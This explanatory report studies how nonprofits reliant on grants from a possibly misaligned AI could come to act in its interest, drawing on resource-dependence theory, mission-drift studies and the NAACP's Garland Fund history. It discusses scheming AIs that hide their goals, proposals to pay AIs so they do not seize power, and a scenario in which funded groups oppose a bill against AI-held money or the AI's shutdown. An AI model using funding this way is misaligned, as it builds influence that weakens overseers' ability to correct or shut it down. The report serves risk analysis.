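# How nonprofits that depend on grants from an AI system could come to serve its interests

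## Grants, grantees and how an AI could come to fund organizations

Nonprofits pay for much of their work with grants from foundations, governments, companies and wealthy individuals. Scholars have long asked whether this money changes what the recipients do, especially when much of it comes from one source. In recent years, a few AI safety researchers have proposed that AI companies pay their AI systems, including systems that may have goals nobody intended, and let those systems direct the money to causes of their choice. If a company did this, some nonprofits could come to rely on an AI for their income. Nobody has studied such a nonprofit, so most of the evidence concerns human funders and applies only partly to an AI.

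### How grants work

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to repay. The Council on Foundations' *Glossary of Philanthropic Terms* describes it as an award of funds for charitable activities. The giver is called the funder, and the organization that receives the grant is the grantee. Grant-making charities in England and Wales alone awarded £17.84 billion in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant making*. A foundation typically decides on grant requests every quarter or once a year, and a staff member called a program officer reviews them before they reach the board.

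A funder gets no goods in return for a grant, but it does get work it wanted done. Under the Charity Commission's guidance for trustees, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, a charity may fund only work that advances its own purposes. The funder and grantee therefore share some aims before the grant is made, so the grant does not explain all their later agreement.

A restricted grant pays for a specified use, such as a project or premises. With an unrestricted grant, the grantee chooses how to spend the money. The Charity Commission allows a charity to make unrestricted grants only to charities with the same purposes as its own or narrower ones. A charity that relieves poverty across the UK can make an unrestricted grant to one that relieves poverty in Wales, but not the other way round. American foundations usually call unrestricted money general operating support. GEO's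 *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), a survey by an association of US grantmakers, found that the median foundation gave 38 percent of its grant budget in this form, up from around 20 percent, where it had stayed for nearly two decades.

Even unrestricted grants can come with conditions. *Private Foundation Grantmaking* (Chaney and Tsadick, 2025) includes a sample letter for lawyers to use for a general operating grant paid in three instalments. The foundation makes each payment only if it finds, "in its sole discretion", that the grantee has performed satisfactorily and is likely to continue doing so. Otherwise, it can stop the payments and reclaim money. The template doesn't show how often foundations use this power, and many may never use it. But a grantee waiting for its second instalment has reason to wonder what the foundation would consider satisfactory.

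The larger uncertainty is whether the funder will make a new grant when the term ends, because otherwise the money stops. Under the Mott Foundation's *Types of Support*, a grantee seeking renewal must apply at least 60 days before the current grant runs out, with the same type of information as before, and the foundation will not process the request while any report is overdue or unacceptable. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Effective Philanthropy Inc*, a public list of its grants to an organization that studies foundations, shows three consecutive grants that each provided $100,000 a year, with $200,000 for 2023 and 2024, $100,000 for 2025, and $200,000 for 2026 and 2027. A recurring grant is one that runs for a fixed term and that the funder may renew.

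How soon a grantee must seek funding again depends on the funder. In GEO's survey, 87 percent of grantmakers gave at least some multiyear grants, though that figure includes grants for single projects. Long-term unrestricted grants are less common. *From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey by the funders' association Exponent Philanthropy in which 80 percent of foundations made operating grants for a single year and only 32 percent made them for several. Even at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which has deliberately moved towards longer terms, the median multiyear grant lasts two years. A grantee may well be drafting its next request a year after winning a renewal.

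A hypothetical policy institute advises legislators on technology and has a budget of $2 million a year. One funder provides $800,000 of that, or 40 percent, on two-year terms, so each renewal is worth $1.6 million. If the funder kept to the Mott Foundation's timetable, the institute would have to apply again by about the twenty-second month. A restricted grant might pay for a programme on data privacy, and the funder could check that the programme took place. With an unrestricted grant, the director could spend the money on rent or on research the funder had never heard of. Either way, the director knows when the money will run out. The 40 percent share alone does not establish whether the institute is dependent on the funder, in the sense of needing something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

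### Misaligned AI and the case for paying it

Developers train an AI system towards goals they choose, such as following instructions, but training is imprecise and the system may end up with different goals. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers worry most about "schemers", misaligned systems that hide their goals by behaving well while humans are checking and pursue them when they can.

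The case for paying such a system is that it would then have something to lose by rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, uses the field's stock example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. If the AI openly made paperclips, its developers would modify it or shut it down. Rebellion might fail too, but the AI gives up little by trying. Regular pay that it could spend on its goal, and would forfeit by rebelling, gives it a reason not to rebel. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly argued that an agent with no cooperative options can only choose uncooperative ones.

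*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists what developers would hope to buy with the money: evidence that the system is misaligned, useful safety work, and restraint from trying to seize power. Evidence is the most promising of these because humans can often check it immediately. Restraint is much harder to verify, and a developer might learn only years later whether it got what it paid for.

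It is uncertain whether payment would motivate an AI. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In one version, the objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time. However, the money had no more effect than an offer to take the objection directly to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models, so the experiment is only weak evidence that pay motivates an AI. It does show that money can already reach causes that a model has picked, because the two researchers donated the $4,000.

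### Two proposals

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the first proposal in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. It covers "early" systems, which have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, whether directly or through a successor. The developer would offer to donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that particular AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knows about.

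*Making deals with early schemers* proposes that a board of trustees represent the AI, as long as they do nothing illegal and nothing that actively endangers humanity. The AI and the trustees would decide together how to use the money. Once the developer can at least partly confirm that the AI is keeping its side of the deal, the AI could spend part of the donation as it wishes, provided the spending does no harm. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until society has stabilized after the arrival of advanced AI, when better tools should reveal whether the AI cheated. One comment on the proposal argues for earlier payment. The law offers no ready way to bind trustees to such a client, so the proposal also calls for choosing trustees who care about the mission.

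An AI paid under a deal could spend the payment on computing power to reflect on its own values, invest it for later, or donate it to its favourite cause area. That cause may be an ordinary one. For example, Redwood Research mentions an AI that cares about animal welfare among the misaligned systems that might accept a deal. Such an AI might want to support animal charities, which would then have a funder whose goals its developers never intended.

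Forethought's June 2026 proposal relies on small regular payments that the AI can spend now. Such payments would not deter an AI that values every extra dollar equally and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. It would try unless it was offered at least half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100.

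The paper's main example gives the AI the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows but never exceeds it. A rebellion with a 50 percent chance of bringing unlimited wealth, and that brings nothing if it fails, is therefore worth 0.5. Now suppose that humans promise to pay x dollars for cooperation and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance they will keep the promise. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x reaches roughly $394. Spread out as a wage, with future payments discounted at 10 percent a year, this is about 10 cents a day.

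The 10 cents depends heavily on how risk-averse the AI is. With an aversion 10,000 times weaker, the sum rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. The calculation also requires the AI to think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, which the most powerful systems might not. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, both as a margin for error and because AIs may have moral claims of their own. Each running copy of a model would receive its own pay.

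The developer could pay an AI in money or computing time. Wages suit continuing work, while a lump sum suits a single act such as a confession. For work that nobody can yet judge, the developer would promise a lump sum further in the future. The AI could spend its pay on anything it liked, "subject to some vetting", perhaps through a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. The paper acknowledges that an AI might save up, or use the money against humans, but argues that small sums would add little to the power of systems that will be running companies and advising leaders anyway, and that developers would probably shut down any AI they saw using its money suspiciously.

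### From payments to recurring grants

AI systems cannot own property because they have no "legal identity for holding money", as *How to Count AIs* (2026) puts it, so humans or legal entities would hold it for them. For a grantee, who holds the money matters less than who picks the recipients. An AI funder is an AI system whose choices decide where money or computing power goes, whether or not humans hold the legal title. Under the Redwood Research proposal, the AI would be an AI funder to the extent that the trustees follow its wishes.

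Neither proposal is a plan for a grant programme. The AI would have to prefer giving to nonprofits over its other options, and do so repeatedly. Wages or the returns on an invested donation could fund repeated grants, though at 10 cents a day, covering the institute's $800,000 would take a year's pay from some 22,000 copies. Other writers propose that humans make the donations. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, suggests that they donate to causes that further the AI's goals in exchange for its help.

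The safeguards in these schemes concern how the AI spends its money. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, for example, makes payment conditional on the AI spending it in an acceptable way. A grant to a lawful policy institute for its normal work would probably pass such a check. A grant that came without instructions would not look odd either. In Chaney and Tsadick's sample letter, the grantee confirms that the foundation has earmarked none of the money for influencing legislation and that there is no spoken or written agreement to the contrary. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much lasting influence they bring, and treats payments that rank high on both as the most likely to help an AI seize power. How much lasting influence a grant to a nonprofit brings depends on how grants affect the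 organizations that receive them.

A misaligned AI could make recurring grants to nonprofits whose work is lawful and useful, without ever telling them what to do. According to the argument about AI funders, some of these nonprofits would become allied organizations after several renewals, meaning that their own interests would lead them to act for the AI when a decision affects them both. They would not need to share the AI's goals or even know what those goals are. Suppose legislators ask an institute funded by such an AI about a bill to freeze all money held on behalf of AI systems. The AI has not contacted the director about the bill, but the institute would lose $800,000 a year if the bill passed.

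## What makes an organization dependent on a funder

Losing $800,000 a year would hurt the institute less if it could raise the money elsewhere. Scholars of organizations have studied this kind of dependence since the 1960s. According to their main account, resource-dependence theory, whoever controls something an organization needs has power over that organization.

### Power and dependence

The theory takes its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson pointed out that the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. Many studies at the time instead treated power as an attribute of a person or group, and ranked the members of a community by how much they had.

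Emerson defined actor A's dependence on actor B as directly proportional to A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help or hinder, and inversely proportional to the availability of those goals outside the relationship. Alternatives that demand more of A count for less, so a second funder that wants twice the paperwork is a poorer alternative than one that doesn't. He defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. His main claim is that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, which he wrote as Pba = Dab. He gave no formula for combining the two parts of dependence, because he thought only evidence could settle how they combine.

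Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when the funder demands something the grantee does not want to do. A funder that never asks for anything, such as an AI that makes grants without instructions, could therefore have a great deal of power without anyone noticing. But Emerson's equation concerns what such a funder could get by asking, and does not establish that a grantee changes anything when the funder asks for nothing.

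Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party revises its values so that giving in hurts less. An institute that dropped a project its funder disliked might come to believe the project had never mattered much. This would make the director feel better without reducing the funder's power.

### The three conditions

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied Emerson's idea to organizations. A university lecture by Jaquette, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, sets out their three conditions. An organization is highly dependent on another party when all of them hold:

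- The resource is important, meaning that the organization requires it to keep operating or to survive.
- The other party has discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it.
- The organization has few alternative sources.

A resource's importance has two parts, magnitude and criticality. Magnitude is the share of an organization's total inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for. Steel, for example, makes up a larger share of Toyota's inputs than of Dell's. Criticality is whether the organization could keep operating without the resource. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) notes that a resource may be a very small part of total costs and still be critical.

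Jaquette uses electricity to illustrate a supplier's discretion over who receives a resource. Every organization needs electricity, but the electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it to one of them. A foundation, however, can usually refuse to renew a grant.

According to Pfeffer and Salancik, even an important resource causes an organization no trouble while the supply is stable and ample. The organization becomes vulnerable when the supply might stop. A grant that comes up for renewal every two years creates this uncertainty, even if the funder has renewed it each time.

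Dependence also affects who has influence inside an organization. Pfeffer and Salancik saw an organization as a shifting set of coalitions with different goals, in which the people who bring in scarce resources have the most influence. In Jaquette's example, science and engineering faculty at the University of Arizona had more influence than their colleagues because they won the federal research money. At the policy institute, the person who handles the largest grant might gain more say over the research agenda without the funder doing anything to bring that about.

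Nienhüser's review of the evidence concludes that the theory is well confirmed. In one study, Israeli managers were more willing to meet hypothetical government demands if their companies sold a larger share of their output to the state. Another, a survey of more than 80 nonprofits and 73 state organizations, found that the more important a resource was, the more influence its controller had. These are correlations, and a company that already got on with the government may have found it easier to win government business. Most of the other tests concern companies. Researchers also use the theory less than its fame suggests. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every article citing the 1978 book in 29 leading journals and found that the vast majority cited it only in passing.

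### Why the funder's share of the budget is a poor measure

Magnitude is the easiest part of dependence to measure because it appears in a grantee's accounts, but it leaves out criticality, discretion and alternatives. Suppose the institute loses a funder that provided 10, 40 or 70 percent of its $2 million budget. Other funders make up 90 percent of the loss within the year if the money is easy to replace, but only 20 percent if it is hard to replace.

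| Funder's share | Grant per year | Shortfall if easy to replace | Shortfall if hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $200,000 | $20,000 (1 percent of budget) | $160,000 (8 percent) |
| 40 percent | $800,000 | $80,000 (4 percent) | $640,000 (32 percent) |
| 70 percent | $1.4 million | $140,000 (7 percent) | $1.12 million (56 percent) |

Losing the 10 percent funder in the hard case costs the institute more than losing the 70 percent funder in the easy one. Losing a funder that provides 40 percent could leave an awkward shortfall of $80,000 or one as large as a third of the budget. The share is still some indication of dependence, because large shares will often be hard to replace. The institute would probably find it harder to raise $1.4 million than $200,000.

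The other conditions also affect how dependent an organization is. If the 10 percent grant pays for the only database the institute's research runs on, the research stops when the grant ends. A funder that provides 70 percent of the institute's income may have little power if a legal deed obliges it to pay every year regardless of what the institute publishes. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2006), nonprofits have more autonomy when their largest funder provides little of their income, but the combined burden of all their funders' conditions can outweigh this.

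### When the funder needs its grantees

Dependence can run both ways. Emerson wrote a second equation for each relationship, Pab = Dba, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Both parties can therefore have a lot of power over each other. Funders need things that money alone does not provide. Nonprofit Quarterly lists political legitimacy, public recognition, reliable contractors, information about communities, and help in meeting legal duties such as a foundation's required minimum payout.

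Some grantees have bargaining power because funders benefit from being associated with them. Rauh (2010), in *NGOs, Foreign Donors, and Organizational Processes*, quotes the coordinator of a small Mexican NGO (non-governmental organization, the usual term for a nonprofit in development work) who said that foundations sought it out more than it sought them. The foundations wanted a partner with its good reputation, so the NGO could negotiate the terms of its grants.

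Pfeffer and Salancik combined both directions of dependence in one concept, interdependence. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) split it into mutual dependence, or how much the two parties need each other, and power imbalance, or how unequal those needs are. Gulati and Sytch (2007) treat mutual dependence as the sum of the two parties' dependence on each other and power imbalance as the difference. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, the institute's dependence on its funder is 9 and the funder's dependence on the institute is 8. The sum is 17 and the difference is 1. With scores of 2 and 1, the difference would still be 1, but either side could leave without losing much. With scores of 9 and 1, the institute could not leave without serious harm, while the funder would barely notice its departure.

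Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. As Gulati and Sytch explain the argument, a weaker company always has a motive to absorb the partner it depends on, but it can overcome the partner's resistance only if the partner needs it too. The finding about mergers does not carry over to nonprofits, which cannot normally buy their funders, but a measure of their dependence that mixes mutual dependence with power imbalance can still hide opposite effects.

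Mutual dependence also seems to make partners cooperate. Gulati and Sytch studied two large US car manufacturers and their suppliers. The manufacturers did better where the two sides depended heavily on each other, partly because they worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse where the supplier was the more dependent side. Piskorski and Casciaro found something similar in American industries' profit rates from 1977 to 1992. Where mutual dependence is high, the stronger side can end up worse off than an equal partner would be, because disputes over fairness shrink the gains from trade.

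Of these findings, one by Mark Mizruchi, cited by Gulati and Sytch, is closest to the idea of an allied organization. When two industries traded heavily with each other and had few other partners, their companies tended to behave alike in politics. Companies that depend on the same trade share an interest in its survival and can act on it without being told to. But those companies needed each other as trading partners. An AI funder with hundreds of suitable nonprofits to choose from would have little need for any one of them. It would need the institute more if legislators trusted only a handful of organizations on AI property.

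### How grantees respond

Pfeffer and Salancik assumed that managers choose strategies to protect their autonomy, and their book covers ways of evading a demand, such as creating the illusion of having already met it. Critics often object that their theory treats grantees as passive, but Rauh's account of the literature suggests that this criticism better fits neoinstitutional theory, which explains organizations' behaviour mostly by habit and conformity to the norms of their field.

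In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver combined the two theories to describe five ways organizations respond to outside pressure, ordered from most passive to most active. Rauh applied these five responses to NGOs in poorer countries and their foreign donors, mostly using cases from Wallace, Bornstein and Chapman's study of British donors and African NGOs.

| Response | Tactics | Among NGOs |
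|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Habit, imitation, compliance | Adopting the planning forms that nearly all donors use |
| Compromise | Balancing, pacifying, bargaining | Handing in late or poor reports; negotiating terms |
| Avoidance | Concealment, buffering, escape | Setting targets low so that results look good; not applying to restrictive donors |
| Defiance | Dismissing, challenging, attacking | Refusing to use the forms; turning a donor down |
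| Manipulation | Co-opting, influencing, controlling | Very unlikely to last when the NGO depends on the donor, in Rauh's view |

Several South African NGOs in that study repeatedly turned donors down until they got agreements on their own terms, including money for core costs. But Rauh acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence on NGOs that resist, and that many of the reports are anecdotal.

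*Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (AbouAssi, 2012) makes a more controlled comparison of four environmental NGOs in Lebanon, which were similar in size, worked in the same region, and were funded by the same two foreign government agencies. Over four funding cycles, the donors' priorities moved from rural development to welfare, then to good governance, and finally to democracy and human rights. One NGO took money in only three of its eight possible grant decisions (two donors over four cycles). It resumed work with one donor when that donor's interest in institutions matched its own work on environmental law, and left again when the priority became human rights. Another took money in seven of the eight, and went from planting trees to services for old people and a project on voting choices. A third mostly kept to the environment by redesigning its projects to fit the donors' priorities.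 Its "good governance" project, for example, was a campaign to lobby politicians about the environment.

AbouAssi sorts such reactions into exit, voice, loyalty and "adjustment", a category he added for grantees that adapt deliberately and voluntarily. All four NGOs faced the same shifts by the same two donors, so the shifts alone cannot explain why the NGOs responded differently. Two of them had more diverse income, however, and so depended less on the donors. Four cases are too few to show how much of the variation came from money and how much from conviction.

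*Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper by Tremblay-Boire, includes a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities. Fifteen reported that a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three of those complied, while others refused or negotiated. Charities may not like to admit giving in, so the number that complied could be higher, but the answers suggest that charities don't automatically obey their funders.

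Grantees can also change the relationship itself. Emerson derived four ways of making an unequal relationship more equal from his definition of dependence, and NGOs have used all of them:

- The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one offers. The Comité Fronterizo de Obreras, a labour rights organization in Rauh's study, takes money only from a few like-minded donors, and is short of staff as a result.
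- It can find other sources. Oxfam's *6 ways Local NGOs in Ghana are facing up to Shrinking Aid*, which draws on 65 interviews, reports NGOs seeking new donors, asking the public for money and setting up businesses.
- It can make itself more valuable to the stronger party, as the Mexican NGO did through its reputation.
- It can join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go. Indian NGOs working with the World Bank in the 1990s formed a joint organization and spent over six months negotiating the project agreement, including how they would report on their spending.

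The theory therefore allows for active grantees, but it gives little help in predicting which response a grantee will choose. Nienhüser notes that Pfeffer and Salancik described the options and gave examples, but never worked out when an organization complies or resists. They did warn that compliance is risky, because a party that gets its way once expects to succeed again and asks for more.

The evidence of resistance has a more serious limit when the funder is an AI. The Canadian charities and Lebanese NGOs knew what they were refusing, because the charities had received a request and the NGOs had read the donors' calls for proposals. If an AI funder never stated a priority, a director determined to stay independent could refuse only the grant itself.

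### Computing power and AI labour

An AI funder might give computing time or its own work instead of money. Resource-dependence theory can also apply to this kind of support, since Wry and colleagues list physical resources, information and social legitimacy alongside money as sources of influence.

Donated computing power is fairly easy to replace when several companies rent it out by the hour. An institute that lost $100,000 worth could buy the same amount for $100,000, so it would depend on the donor about as much as if the grant had been cash. Replacement would be harder if chips were scarce, if a project needed thousands of them at once, or if the institute had written its software for one provider's machines. A donor may also be freer than a seller to withdraw computing time, because a customer with a contract has a claim to the machines until the contract ends and a recipient of donated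 time may not.

Relying on AI labour is more like relying on an employee. Jaquette says that his research assistants take one to two years to train, and that he then lives in fear that they will leave. Nienhüser describes a study by Baker and Aldrich in which company founders worried about irreplaceable staff and protected themselves by recruiting others with the same skills. An institute could do the same by also using a second AI system. If it had kept good records too, the second system might take over faster than a new employee could. The switch would be much harder if no other system could do the work equally well, or if the institute had laid off the analysts who used to do it.

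The price of AI labour may be a poor measure of how much a grantee depends on it. Suppose an AI funder does research for the institute, using $50,000 of computing time a year, or 2.5 percent of the institute's budget. If another company's system can do the same research for $50,000, the institute hardly depends on the funder. If the only alternative is to hire four analysts at $120,000 each, replacing the AI would cost $480,000 a year, or 24 percent of the budget. The institute's accounts might not show the AI's work, since no money changed hands.

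The AI would not have sole discretion over its labour either, because its developer decides whether it runs. If the developer shut the AI down, trustees might keep paying the institute's cash grant, but the AI's labour would stop the same day. An institute that relied on that labour would therefore have its own reason to oppose the shutdown.

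## Mission drift and how it is measured

A grantee could depend heavily on a funder for years without changing what it does. Researchers often study such changes as mission drift. Critics of nonprofits apply the term to almost any change they dislike, which makes claims of mission drift hard to test.

### What counts as drift

Mission drift is a lasting gap between what an organization's founders set it up to do and what it does, when the organization did not choose that gap for the sake of its mission. An unusual project that ends after a year is not drift, because the gap does not last. A charity that takes up a second disease after a vaccine has ended the first has a lasting gap, but it chose to adapt because its original work was finished. A food bank that opens another warehouse has grown without changing what it does.

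Goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end, is easy to confuse with mission drift. A policy institute, for example, raises money so that it can advise legislators. If its director starts to judge every report by whether it will help with the next grant renewal, raising money has become the aim, even if the institute keeps publishing the same kinds of report for the same readers. Unlike drift, displacement may change only an organization's reasons and not what it does. It can lead to drift later, when a large grant becomes available for other work.

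The usual vocabulary makes these cases hard to tell apart. Berlan (2013), in *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, notes that critics accuse nonprofits of "drifting", "stretching" or "creeping" when they change too readily, and of "stickiness" when they don't change enough. Minkoff and Powell, whom he cites, use more neutral terms, including accommodation, displacement, proactive change, reorientation and resistance. A director may describe a change as reorientation while a critic calls it drift, and we can't decide who is right without knowing the reasons for the change.

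Suppose a foundation offers $300,000 a year for workshops that teach schoolteachers about technology. The institute has only ever advised legislators, but it applies because the grant exists, and it wins the grant and two renewals. The workshops are now a lasting departure from its work with legislators. One way to test whether the institute chose them on their merits is to ask what it would have done with an unrestricted $300,000. If the board would have hired two more legislative analysts, the workshops are mission drift. If the board had wanted to reach teachers for years but lacked the money, the grant only made an existing plan possible.

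How much the original mission loses depends on what the workshops cost. If the grant covers them in full, the institute still spends $2 million on advising legislators, although that is now 87 percent of its spending instead of all of it. If the workshops cost $400,000, the institute has to cut $100,000 a year from that advising to pay for them.

By contrast, a grant for research on whether AI systems should be able to own property would not cause drift under this definition. Advising legislators on that question is within the institute's mission, even if the institute would never have picked the subject without the grant. The funder would still have influenced the institute by changing what it works on. Drift is therefore narrower than influence, and an AI funder could benefit from a grantee that has not drifted.

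### What researchers can observe

Mission statements are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the weakest. Berlan describes a nonprofit that created a post to head its programmes and, within a year, went from scattered one-time projects to long-term work in particular communities, but its mission statement stayed the same, word for word. He also cites the management scholar Mark Moore, who observed that leaders can restate a mission more abstractly until it covers an activity they already wanted to carry on. A statement as broad as "improving public understanding of technology" would cover the institute's workshops from the first day. A reworded statement doesn't necessarily indicate drift either, since an organization may simplify the wording and go on working as before.

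Tax returns allow comparisons across many more organizations. Larger US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, in which they describe their mission and report spending on their three largest programmes. A researcher can use thousands of returns to track how spending shifts between programmes over a decade. But charities write the descriptions themselves and can describe a new programme in terms that fit the old mission. The return also records little about what a charity says in public or why it changed a programme. It is hard to tell from the return how much a charity depends on one funder, because the form combines foundation grants with other private gifts and the public copy leaves out donors' names.

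Researchers can ask managers in surveys whether their goals changed and whether a funder was the reason. The answers depend on memory and candour, as did those from the Canadian charities that rarely reported giving in to a funder. Surveys also leave out organizations that have closed, including any that refused to change.

Case histories, built from minutes, letters and interviews, are the best evidence of why a nonprofit changed and in what order events occurred. But researchers can study only a few organizations in such depth, and they tend to choose ones where something happened. Berlan combined four case histories with data on 152 internationally active nonprofits over 14 years to try to get the benefits of both.

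### What the studies found

*Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory* (Bullock, 2022), the largest of these tests, found no evidence that charities with commercial or government income drift more than others, although Bullock had expected them to. It used a random sample of 8,359 tax returns from 961 publicly supported US charities, covering 2010 to 2021. Neither the management practices that resource-dependence theory recommends nor stigma attached to the organization made a statistically significant difference to drift.

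Berlan compared two explanations of why nonprofits change their missions, leadership, strategy and structure. The first is that they respond to outside pressure, with their own characteristics affecting how strongly they respond. The second is that people inside the organization hold different ideas of its mission, form coalitions around them and compete. Neither the statistics nor the case histories gave much support to the first explanation, but the case histories supported the second. Funding could still matter in competition between coalitions, because a large grant might strengthen the coalition that brought it in.

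Other studies do connect funding with change. *Resource dependence patterns, goal change, and social value in nonprofit organizations* reports that nonprofits facing more competition for money changed their goals more, and that goal change under strong competition reduced the social value they produced. Diverse income helped them maintain that value. The article treats the changes as largely involuntary. But the link between competition and goal change is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a nonprofit that keeps moving into newly popular causes will meet more rivals there. Competition also differs from dependence, since the institute could rely on one funder that no other organization had approached.

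Corporate foundations are closer to the case of one dominant funder, because a single company usually sets up the foundation and provides most of its money. Among 214 Chinese corporate foundations that carried out 16,765 grant-making projects between 2009 and 2022, a foundation was more likely to change the mix of causes it supported when its company changed its lines of business. The link was weaker where the foundation's executives had a nonprofit background or where more of its money came from other donors. In those foundations, work related to the stated mission was also better protected than their other giving.

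Nonprofits that rely on one sponsor therefore seem to change their activities more. However, companies often have seats on their foundations' boards and can order a project to start or stop, so a funder that gave money without orders might have much less effect. A change in the mix of causes is also not necessarily drift, since a foundation with a broad charitable purpose can move from schools to hospitals and still serve that purpose.

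### What Bullock's result means for a single grant-maker

Bullock's result is evidence against the claim that government contracts and sales routinely pull charities away from their missions. The study used twelve years of returns from 961 charities, enough to have a fair chance of detecting drift that common.

It has much less bearing on a charity with one dominant grant-maker. A museum may earn 60 percent of its income commercially, from tickets, but no single visitor could harm it by staying away. Government income may come from a dozen agencies, some of which must follow fixed rules about whom they pay. The categories of commercial and government income exclude grants from private foundations. They also don't measure how much discretion a funder has or whether the charity could find money elsewhere, which are two of Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions for dependence.

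An effect limited to a few charities could also go undetected in a sample of this kind. Suppose that 48 of the 961 charities, or 5 percent, got most of their income from one private funder, and that drift was 10 percentage points more common among them. The rate of drift in the whole sample would rise by only half a point, and sorting charities by their government or commercial income would not pick out the 48. This possibility is not evidence that dominant grant-makers cause drift. Showing that they do would require evidence from organizations with such a funder, and the best-documented dispute about one is nearly a century old.

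### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In the 1910s and early 1920s, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization, put most of its effort into fighting lynching and other mob violence against black Americans. It then received a grant from the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. By the mid-1930s, the NAACP's main legal campaign was against unequal and segregated schools. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against school segregation.

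The Fund began in 1922 with about $1 million that a young heir, Charles Garland, had at first refused to inherit. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it to a board of liberals and radicals. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the decade, was the only black director the Fund ever had. Its first grants to the NAACP, $2,500 in 1922 and $865.50 in early 1923, paid to publicize a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate.

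Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Fund then redirected the NAACP from racial violence to education. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use money to shape the agenda of vulnerable civil rights organizations. The idea comes from economists' work on regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who regulate them. Francis expects capture to be most likely when an organization is young and funders are scarce, or when its finances are unstable. The NAACP was an obvious candidate because, before the Fund, it had received no foundation money and no gift of $1,000 or more.

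Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940, 11 sets a year for 29 years, to establish the organisation's priorities. She coded them for criminal justice, education, labour and voting, using keywords such as "lynching" and "mob violence" for criminal justice and "schools" and "teacher" for education. Because she read the minutes instead of only searching them, she could discard false matches, such as "union" used to mean a marriage. Racial violence received the most attention in every year from 1911 to 1931, after which attention shifted sharply towards education.

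The timing fits her account, since the Fund approved its large grant in 1930. But a count of mentions measures what the board discussed, which may differ from what it most wanted to do. The grant was the NAACP's largest ever and was for lawsuits that included school cases, so the board would have had lawyers to hire and budgets to approve. Education would have filled more of the minutes after 1930 even if the NAACP had resented the subject.

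Francis therefore relies on the records of how the grant came about. Garland had told the directors in 1922 not to control the policy of any group they funded, and for some years they only answered applications. In May 1929, at the urging of the Fund's treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, the board stopped taking applications and limited itself to projects that its own members or committees sponsored. A committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett then proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a campaign on schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the proposed budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

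Other directors found the plan too expensive and too remote from the labour movement, the Fund's main interest. The committee began to cut it to $100,000 and needed figures from Walter White of the NAACP. On 8 March 1930, Ernst complained to White that White's delay was hurting their case. White asked Johnson for advice, and Johnson replied that Ernst seemed to want the "legalistic" plans but that White ought to make "ours". On 13 March, White asked Ernst to tell him "specifically what you want" and promised to supply it. Two weeks later he sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and added that he had no pride of authorship. The final 19-page plan covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing, with only two small references to racial violence. The Fund's board approved it by six votes to five.

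These letters are good evidence that White wrote to a funder's specification and disliked it. They are weaker evidence about the choice between work on lynching and work on schools, because the passages that Francis quotes from the March letters mention neither. White complained that he had already supplied the costs, and the lawsuits he named as ready to start were about voting. Francis has better evidence of his preferences from January, when Johnson asked him for examples of the NAACP's work on labour. White put its work against racial violence first and left out education, and Francis reads this as quiet disapproval of the new plan.

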